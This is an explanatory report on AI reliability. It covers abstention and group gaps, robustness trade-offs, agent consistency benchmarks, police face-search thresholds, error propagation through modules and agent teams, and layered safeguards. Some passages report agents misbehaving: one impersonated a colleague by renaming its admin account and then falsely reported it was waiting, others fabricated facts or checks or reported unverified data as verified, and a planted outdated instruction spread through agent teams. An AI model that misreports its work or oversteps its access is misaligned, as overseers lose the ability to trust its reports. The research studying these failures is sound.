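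They have also had to wait for the software. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests in early 2026. By late 2026 it planned to make the software available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The same plan includes a new law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police are still searching at the biased settings in the meantime.

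### Abstention and group gaps

Abstaining when confidence is low usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for some groups if the system has high confidence in its wrong answers about those groups.

Suppose a program has to recognise waterbirds in 1,000 photographs, 900 with water in the background and 100 with land. It has learned to rely partly on the background, so it often gives a wrong answer with high confidence when the bird is on land.

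| | All answers | Only confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on water | 855 of 900 right (95%) | 800 of 810 right (98.8%) |
| Bird on land | 60 of 100 right (60%) | 20 of 50 right (40%) |
| Total | 91.5% | 95.3% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost four points, but accuracy on the smaller group drops by 20 points. The program also answers for 90% of the birds on water but only half of those on land. An evaluator who saw only the overall risk-coverage curve would see an improvement.

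*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data. Across five image and text datasets, letting models abstain tended to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups, especially where a misleading cue such as the background was involved. For some groups, accuracy fell as the models abstained more. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) found that the same can happen when a system predicts a quantity instead of a category.

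Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Abstention then improved results for every group, so the damage came from how the earlier models had learned, and abstention had exposed it. This training needs group labels in the training data, which some organisations don't have. An organisation that can't retrain its model can still check accuracy and coverage for each group at the threshold it plans to use, if it has labels for a test set.

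### Must robustness cost accuracy?

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel so slightly that people don't notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, includes such altered images in the training data. It helps against the attack but tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some kinds of data. In a simplified version of their example, a classifier sorts cats from dogs. Ear shape indicates the right animal 95% of the time. Thousands of faint features, such as slight differences in texture, are almost useless individually but together identify the animal almost perfectly. An attacker can't change the ears but can reverse all the faint features.

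An attacked cat then usually has a cat's ears and a dog's texture. So does an untouched dog with unusual ears. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it can be right about one only by being wrong about the other. If the clear feature is right with probability p, where p is at least one half, then

accuracy under attack ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × ordinary error rate

When p is 95%, the fraction is 19. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of ordinary images can therefore correctly classify at most 19% of attacked images.

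Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't overlap like this. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, any two images with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. An attacked image of a cat therefore stays much closer to the original than to any image of a dog in the collection, and a classifier could in principle label both the original and attacked images correctly. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which either failed to make the classifier's output change smoothly enough or produced classifiers that didn't generalize well to new images.

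The proof in the reply shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to train one on a limited number of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used far more computing power and artificial training images. Their best model correctly classified about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and about 94% of ordinary ones, while the best undefended classifiers exceed 99% on ordinary ones. They also estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90% under attack, because some attacks alter these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits.

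When classes in the data overlap, the trade-off follows from arithmetic. For ordinary photographs, most of it seems to come from training methods and a shortage of data, and better methods have reduced that part without eliminating it. Neither result applies directly to typing errors or reworded prompts, because no attacker chooses those to do the most damage.

### Fifteen agents and twelve measures

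Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

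Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model had that setting. The team then reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. A language model checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

| Dimension | Measures | Main result |
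|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; cost and time | Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run |
| Robustness | Tool failures; changed formats; reworded instructions | Most coped with failures and formats, but rewording hurt some far more than others |
| Predictability | Calibration; discriminative power; Brier score | Calibration improved in newer models; discriminative power improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
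| Safety | Share of runs that break no rule; severity of violations | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. That rise may partly reflect higher accuracy, because predictability is scored as one minus the Brier score, and an overconfident model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right.

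On GAIA, some of the newest models were better calibrated than older ones but had worse discriminative power, meaning that their confidence scores were less able to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A company that wants people to review the doubtful cases would gain little from the better calibration.

Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer, but they were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Their formula suggests another explanation. If p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a task, then

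outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a small model can look consistent because it never solves the hard tasks. A larger model that sometimes solves them will score lower but be more useful. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show how much this effect contributes to the difference in scores, and it doesn't prove that making a model more capable makes it erratic.

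The study has other limits. The team used only one harness for each benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. Turning off randomness probably made some agents look steadier than they would be in use. Errors in the benchmark can also affect the results. When the team dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability in particular improved, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

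### Would enough capability make all this redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that improvements in models would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary only in this limit of perfect accuracy. They add that agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

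The formula for outcome consistency quantifies this. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², the value if every task had the same success rate. At 60% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so it has to be measured. At 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. The objection is therefore fairly strong for tasks that agents have nearly mastered, and Google's report of significant progress on Humanity's First Exam within six months suggests that agents may soon nearly master some easy tasks.

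High accuracy doesn't limit the harm from the failures that remain. Of two agents that each complete 99% of their tasks, one may occasionally put a file in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes a shared drive. More consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas on different days, and the setting that makes its ideas more varied also makes its answers less repeatable.

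### Choosing between imperfect options

A sensible first step is to discard every option that another one beats. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every property that matters and better on at least one. Plotting two properties against each other makes dominated options easy to spot, and a table does the same job for more. These are the police's options on the laboratory's images:

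| Option | True matches missed | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec at 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% |
| Cognitec at 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% |
| Cognitec at 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Cognitec at 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Cognitec at 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Idemia at 3,500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Idemia's software dominates everything else in the table. Until the police can use it, they can choose among five Cognitec settings. None of these dominates another, because raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

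The next step is to set limits on harms that no benefit elsewhere should offset. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would barely lose points. The limits should be stricter where nobody reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. For face searches, a government might decide that no group's false match rate may exceed 2%, which would leave only 0.85 and 0.90 as options.

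Choosing among the remaining options depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false match. Suppose half the searches are for people in the collection. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 then adds 16 misses per 2,000 searches and prevents 25 false matches, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false match. Going from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 55 misses and prevents only about two false matches, so a police chief should prefer 0.90 only if they consider a false match more than 27 times as bad as a miss. For Black women alone, it would have to be about seven times as bad. On these images 0.85 looks like a good compromise, though another setting might be better for real footage.

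People will disagree about those ratios partly because the two kinds of error harm different people. A miss harms the victim of the crime and anyone the offender later hurts, while a false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually a person from the same group as the suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests but 27% of the top false matches, and Black women made up 1% of arrests but 9% of those matches. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those matches.

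If the reviewers miss the mistake, that person can be seriously harmed. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he says he has never been. The case may not have involved the national database, but a false match from any system can lead to an arrest.

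The police forces that asked for the lower threshold got the extra leads and had to spend time checking them, but other people bore the risk of wrongful arrest. Abstention can also shift harm to other people. If a hospital's program declines to read doubtful scans, it makes fewer errors, but the patients whose scans it declines wait longer for an answer, and they may come mostly from one group. An inconsistent customer-service agent can refund one passenger and refuse another with the same claim, and neither has any way of knowing. An organisation that lists who is harmed by each type of error before it chooses a setting can at least ask some of those people what ratio of one error to another they would accept.

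## How an error passes from one module to the next

In a police face search, software returns possible matches and an operator reviews them. A wrong match harms nobody if the operator rejects it, but if the operator accepts it, the investigator gets a wrong name that a trained person appears to have confirmed.

Engineers use different words for what goes wrong at each point in such a sequence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a fault as a candidate cause of an error, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a violation of what the system is supposed to do. In the face search, the fault might be a threshold that is too low. The error is then the wrong photograph among the results, and the failure is the arrest of an innocent person.

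Not every error leads to a failure. If an agent sends a badly formed request to a database, it gets an error message and can try again. If it sends a patient's records to a stranger, it has failed even if it then completes its task. Errors lead to failures through error propagation, in which later modules use one module's wrong output as if it were right.

### The chain calculation

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then

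chance of success = p^n

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

A 20-step process succeeds about 82% of the time if each step has a 99% success rate, but only about 36% of the time if each has a 95% rate. A developer who wants the whole process to succeed 90% of the time needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each step. The calculation shows why it is risky to judge a long process by the accuracy of its parts, but real systems seldom meet its assumptions.

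Multiplying the steps' success rates ignores, among other things, that later steps can correct earlier mistakes. If each step goes wrong 5% of the time but later steps repair four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. A 20-step task then succeeds about 82% of the time instead of 36%. If the checks also introduce errors into one in 100 of the steps that were right, success drops to about 67%.

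Steps are also rarely independent. Suppose a misleading instruction makes every step go wrong in 5% of tasks, and all other tasks go perfectly. Each step is right 95% of the time, and so is the whole chain. At the other extreme, no task contains more than one mistake, so 20 steps that each go wrong in 1% of tasks cause 20% of tasks to fail. A chain of 20 steps that are each 99% reliable could therefore succeed anywhere from 80% to 99% of the time, depending on how often their mistakes fall in the same tasks. If each step is 95% reliable, the range is zero to 95%.

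Some steps also matter far more than others. If only four of the 20 steps can ruin the result, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds 81% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, then download it and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions in 22 minutes, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

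That run also shows why failure rates for long runs are hard to interpret. Long runs can get an agent into trouble, but an agent in trouble also repeats itself, which makes the run longer. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, runs that reached the step limit succeeded far less often than short ones. Fitting the chain formula to results like those would probably overestimate the damage done by each extra step.

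### How errors get through

Many modules pass on one answer without its probability. Suppose a hospital's speech recogniser processes a spoken dose that could be "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams. From the sound alone, it gives "fifty" 55% and "fifteen" 45%, and it passes on "fifty". The next module has access to past prescriptions, in which doctors ordered 15 milligrams of this drug nine times as often as 50. If it received both candidates with their probabilities, it could weigh 45 × 9 against 55 × 1 and calculate that "fifteen" is about 88% likely to be right. If it receives only "fifty", it has little to indicate that the dose may be wrong.

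Modules that work side by side can have the same problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, tested a program that steers a car from camera images. Three neural networks each estimate the steering angle, and the program takes the average. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better:

| | Clean images | Heavy motion blur |
|---|---|---|
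| Network 1 | 0.065 | 0.104 |
| Network 2 | 0.054 | 0.233 |
| Network 3 | 0.048 | 0.183 |
| Average of the three | 0.045 | 0.143 |

The average performs better than any single network on clean images. With heavy blur, it performs worse than Network 1 alone, because the program gives two very unreliable networks the same weight as Network 1, which still works reasonably well. Giving the unreliable networks less weight would help, but the program would need some way to identify them.

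Developers also tend to test modules on cleaner input than they will get in use. The same researchers compared two versions of a speech recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit. On clean English recordings, the first had a word error rate of 3.5% and the second 21.2%. With heavy background noise, the first version's rate rose to 89.6% and the second's to 24.3%. The second version did better with mild noise than with none, so its clean score may be inaccurate, but that can't account for a reversal this large. A hospital that chose on the clean scores would have picked the wrong version for a noisy ward.

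Damage to the original input can be harder to detect late in a chain, where modules have less direct contact with that input. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined a system that follows people through a video, in which a detector marks people in each frame and a tracker links the marks from frame to frame. One of their two methods for spotting unfamiliar input flagged blur, snow and other distortions at the detector but not at the tracker. They suggest that the first module is easier to monitor because it receives the damaged data directly. In the same way, a garbled recording may reach a summariser as a fluent sentence that names the wrong drug.

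Fluent text passes most checks that look only at text, so someone has to check the result against the real world. The agent waiting for Alex Turner never did this, and it kept waiting even though its screen twice showed evidence that the message had gone to the wrong person.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software did in the seconds before the crash.

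The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later briefly classified her as a bicycle.

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It kept restarting its prediction, even though it had measured a person moving steadily across the road. The changing label might have done little harm if the software had kept using those positions. When the label was "other", the software treated her as standing still. The designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

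About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was coming. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake hard for no reason and create a danger of their own. During that second, the software was supposed to confirm the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. The car didn't warn the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also began to slow down. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

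The detector would have passed a test on its own, because it found Herzberg in plenty of time. The delay might have been reasonable with a prediction module that recognised a hazard four seconds ahead and an operator who was watching the road. The designers of each part relied on something that another part didn't provide.

People who agree on this sequence of events can still disagree about who was at fault. The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Cummings blames the designers for leaving the operator unwarned and unmonitored. Both accounts fit the timeline, but they differ in who they assume could have acted differently.

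### Ways to follow an error

Crash investigators have to work backwards from a single case, but developers can also run experiments. They can insert a known error into one module and watch how far it spreads. Because they know exactly what the error is and where it entered, they can identify it as the cause of later mistakes that depend on it. But planted errors may not behave like natural ones. The detectors that Ansari and Agrahari tested caught planted errors well and did much worse on errors that arose naturally.

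Developers can also replace one module with a perfect substitute, such as a person who supplies correct transcripts, and measure how much the final result improves. Suppose a recogniser and a summariser handle 100 phone calls. The recogniser makes a serious mistake in 20 calls and the summariser in 15, including 10 calls where both do, so the system gets 75 calls right. With perfect transcripts it would get 85 right, if the summariser's own mistakes stayed the same. With a perfect summariser it would get 80 right. The two gains add up to only 15 of the 25 failed calls, because fixing one module doesn't correct the 10 calls where the other also makes a mistake.

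Replacement works well where each module has a correct output, as a recogniser does. It is much harder to specify the perfect search query for an agent's sixth step, because many queries would have worked.

To trace a failure to its origin, someone reads the record of a failed run and looks for the earliest point at which it went wrong. This method deals with natural errors and doesn't need a perfect module, but it takes judgement, as the two accounts of the Uber crash show. It also usually starts from failures, and reading only those won't reveal whether the same kind of mistake is equally common in successful runs.

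### Uncertainty inside a speech recogniser

If uncertainty travelled through a system along with errors, developers could monitor it at one point and know when to distrust the system's output. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested this idea on four systems: the steering program, the video tracker, a dialogue system for tasks such as booking hotels, and the SpeechBrain recogniser. The recogniser has one module that processes the sound and a second that turns the result into text.

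The researchers estimated a module's uncertainty by running it ten times on the same input, each time with a random tenth of the units in some of its layers switched off, and measuring how much the outputs varied. Across the four systems, a change in one module's uncertainty didn't always go with a change in another's. Uncertainty was strongly related to errors in the final output for some modules and weakly for others.

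They also scored how unfamiliar each speech recording was to each module, relative to that module's training data. For five kinds of distortion at three strengths, they compared the 10% of recordings most unfamiliar to the first module with the 10% most unfamiliar to the second. Two random selections of that size would share about 10% of their recordings. The overlap never exceeded 36%, and in many conditions it was below 10%. The rank correlation between the two modules' scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.57, depending on the distortion, the version of the recogniser and the scoring method.

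A developer who monitors only the first module would therefore miss many of the recordings that are unusual for the second. The study also found that rejecting cases that looked unfamiliar or uncertain improved performance on distorted data by up to 38%. However, that was the best result from many combinations, and rejecting difficult cases leaves easier ones. The systems are also several years old, so the exact overlaps matter less than the warning that different inputs can be hard for different modules.

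Distortion can cause many failures even when it looks minor. The dialogue system has four modules in a row, which interpret the user's sentence, keep track of the request, decide what to do and write the reply. Its best version completed 70.5% of dialogues. That fell to 47.5% when each word had a 15% chance of having two letters swapped, and to 3.2% when the chance was 75%. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't measure how much each module contributed to the drop.

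### A planted mistake among agents

Agents pass each other ordinary sentences, which any of them could in principle question. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the first agent in a team. They counted an agent as having adopted the mistake if its output used or relied on the notice, but not if the agent explicitly rejected it.

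The researchers tried this in six popular frameworks for connecting agents. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the mistake, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. How the mistake spread depended on which agents could read which messages. When agents worked in a line, it advanced one agent at a time. When they all reported to a central agent, it jumped to nearly all of them once the central agent had accepted it.

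Where the mistake started made an even bigger difference. In two frameworks with a central agent, Xie and colleagues compared a mistake planted in that agent with the same mistake planted in one of the workers:

| Framework | Agents that adopted it, starting from the centre | Starting from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A chain calculation that gives each of these agents the same reliability would miss this entirely.

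Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for epidemics. If an agent reads messages from k others that have already adopted the mistake, and each has an independent chance β of passing it on, then

chance of adopting it in one round = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For teams in which every agent talks to every other, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37, which means that one mistaken agent passes its mistake to another 37% of the time, and three together do so 75% of the time. The model also includes a chance that an agent drops the mistake in any given round. The fitted values were between zero and 2.5%, so agents in these experiments rarely made the corrections that could keep a mistake from persisting through a long chain.

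An ordinary mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic halfway through a conversation, might spread less because it would be easier to catch. The notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, and the other agents had little way of knowing that it was out of date. The researchers also found that later interventions had more contaminated material to deal with, an average of 1.0 rounds' worth at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. They call this "consensus inertia", but the measure doesn't show that agents resisted the correction, since material would build up like this in almost any team.

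Figures for how much teams of agents amplify errors need a definition. Two widely quoted figures are 17.2 times for agents that work independently and 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator, both compared with a single agent. These figures estimate, from the text generated during each run, how much extra work coordination problems cause, not how many more tasks fail. In the experiments behind them, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent agents 37.0% and coordinated agents 46.3%, so the failure rates were about 1.2 and 1.0 times those of a single agent.

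### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues worked backwards through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, looking in each for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. None of the mistakes had been planted. Nearly all the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which the teams answer questions that mostly require web searches.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and another 67% of the run typically passed before the failure became visible. The most common fault, in 42% of runs, was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. The researchers cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same gap between early mistakes and late symptoms.

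In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the contradiction was in an agent's input and no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

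An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the teams' responses fully removed the mistake. Typically, the team's new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures need some caution because an AI model, a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, annotated each run under written rules, and the researchers have no figure for how often a person would agree with it. As a partial check, they had 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude marked the start of the error within one step of that point in 59% of them. Where the gap was larger, Claude's mark usually came earlier, as expected, because it was looking for the earliest fault, while the people were looking for the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

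Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who knows that a run failed can find the one contradictory sentence in a long record more easily than an agent in the middle of the task. The study has no successful runs for comparison. If agents ignore contradictory evidence just as often when they succeed, the 88% reflects a general habit and is weaker evidence of why these runs failed. The collections date from 2025, and newer agents may be better at using what they read.

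Correctly identifying where an error began isn't enough to know what would have saved a run. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so fixing the first might not have helped, as with the phone calls where both modules introduced errors.

The study's firmest finding came from a text search, without annotation. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by a coordinator, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator and stopped the run. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection had attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the web-browsing agent. A program trained on those labels to identify which agent caused a failure would learn to blame the web-browsing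 agent for crashes it did not cause, and would score well for doing so.

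## Layers of mitigation and when they fail together

In those 25 Magentic-One runs, the content filter blocked a request, but nothing checked the answer that the surrounding software then printed. Engineers who expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes use several in a row, an approach called defence in depth. Each layer should be able to prevent, detect or contain an error independently of the module that made it.

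*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives nuclear power as an example. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant nears the edge of its safe range, a limitation system keeps it running within limits. If that isn't enough, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason devised the best-known image of defence in depth, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and its holes are the errors it misses. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, such as the Uber operator looking at her phone. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, are decisions by designers and managers, such as Uber's choice not to have the car warn her earlier. These decisions may do no harm for years.

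Critics complain that the image doesn't show what the holes are or why they would line up. An investigator can fit it to almost any accident afterwards, but it is little help in predicting the next one. Some accidents may also have no hole to find. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson studied accidents in which the components all worked as specified but interacted in a way nobody expected. Uber's one-second braking delay, for example, worked as designed but used up time that the car needed.

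The image also makes extra slices seem to have no drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a fire suppression system reduces one hazard but creates another, because people now depend on it and it may fail.

The model is still a useful reminder that every layer misses something. But to work out how much protection several layers give, an engineer has to know whether their holes overlap only by chance. A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail on the same case for the same reason.

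### Seven places to put a layer

Developers can add safeguards at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. The table is a rough judgement of what each layer can catch when people run it well. "Some" means the layer catches only certain kinds of the problem.

| Layer | False positives | Embedded bias | Brittleness | Hallucination | Misleading confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
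| Data checks | Some | Yes | Some | Some | No |
| Training | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Input checks | Some | No | Yes | Some | No |
| Output verification | Some | Some | Some | Yes | No |
| Runtime monitor with a safe fallback | No | No | Some | Some | No |
| Human review | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |

Data checks are meant to catch wrong labels, missing groups and missing conditions before training. They can't show how confident the trained model will be. They may also share a weakness with later layers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are often so large that another AI system labels them. If a similar system later checks the model's outputs, it may accept the same mistakes the labeling system made.

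Training can reduce all five problems, for example by penalising wrong guesses or including distorted images. But it gives no guarantee for inputs that differ from the training examples.

Input checks are meant to detect cases outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. A car approved only for motorways has to detect that it has left one and hand over control. These checks help with unfamiliar cases, but a model can also give a wrong or biased answer to an ordinary question.

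Output verification works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A simulator can test a plan, and a compiler and a set of tests can check a program, without knowledge of how the model produced them. If the check fails, the developer's software can return the errors to the model for another attempt. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why agents do well at software engineering and struggle in law, where a qualified person has to assess the result. To check for bias, a system can process an application twice, changing only the applicant's race or gender, and hold it if the decisions differ. This test won't reveal a bias that works through postcodes, because the postcode is the same both times.

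A runtime monitor checks a system's actions and switches to a safe fallback if one would break a limit. For an agent that issues refunds, a few lines of ordinary code could block any payment above the price of the ticket, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent. The code would not stop a smaller refund to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

Human reviewers can use information the system lacks, such as what a customer tells them by phone. But they usually see one case at a time, and bias and brittleness show up only when someone compares many cases.

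Monitoring after release can make that comparison. It can cover all five properties if the organisation learns how cases turned out, though invented facts may stay hidden unless somebody reports them. But some people have already been harmed by the time a pattern appears. Safety performance indicators, which count smaller violations, can give earlier warning. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Frequent breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a problem with the design.

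### How many errors get through

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and 5% of them, or 5,000, are wrong. Three layers each catch 90% of errors. If the layers are independent, each one lets through a tenth of what reaches it, so the share of outputs that are wrong and get past all three is

5% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005%

or five outputs in 100,000. Now suppose 5% of the errors, 250 of them, are invisible to every layer, perhaps because all the layers rely on the same outdated database. Each layer still catches 90% of the 5,000 errors when tested alone. It misses the 250 invisible errors and another 250 of the visible ones, and the layers miss visible errors independently of one another.

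| Layers | Errors left if the layers are independent | Errors left if 250 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 500 |
| Two | 50 | 263 |
| Three | 5 | 251 |
| Four | 0.5 | 250 |

With three layers, about 0.25% of outputs are undetected errors, fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth layer removes less than one more error. A company that tested each layer separately would measure 90% every time and couldn't tell which column applied to it. To find out, it would have to run all the layers on the same errors and count how many get past every layer.

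Layers also flag good outputs. If three checks each wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, and do so independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The checks would flag about 13,500 of the 95,000 correct outputs and 4,995 of the 5,000 errors, so only about 27% of the flagged outputs would be wrong. People who receive that many false alarms may stop responding to flags.

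If the company acted only when at least two checks flagged the same output, false alarms would fall to about 690, but 140 errors would get through instead of five. If the three checks flagged the same correct outputs, the false alarm rate would be just 5%. A modest number of alarms can therefore mean that the checks are accurate or that they flag mostly the same outputs.

### Programs written separately

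The classic test of independence comes from N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, all versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail in one case out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together in only about three cases per million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million cases.

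Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults examined in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately. The participants were students rather than professionals,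 but the program by the most experienced of them, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reported less discouraging results. It found 61 distinct faults in 20 programs, and fewer than 12% were correlated across programs. Most of the shared faults were easy to find with ordinary testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, and adding more teams would not necessarily have fixed those.

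Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. In the main test of a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures clustered around a few bugs, often in parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

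Majority voting still helped. A single program failed in an average of 387 cases, while a group of three using majority voting failed in 131, a reduction of about two-thirds. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, an average group of three would have failed in less than one case per million, and voting would have removed nearly all the failures.

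It is very hard to prove that layers are independent enough for the most dangerous uses. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. An engineer would need hundreds of millions of realistic test cases to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that other arguments for independence aren't strong enough either.

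### One language model checking another

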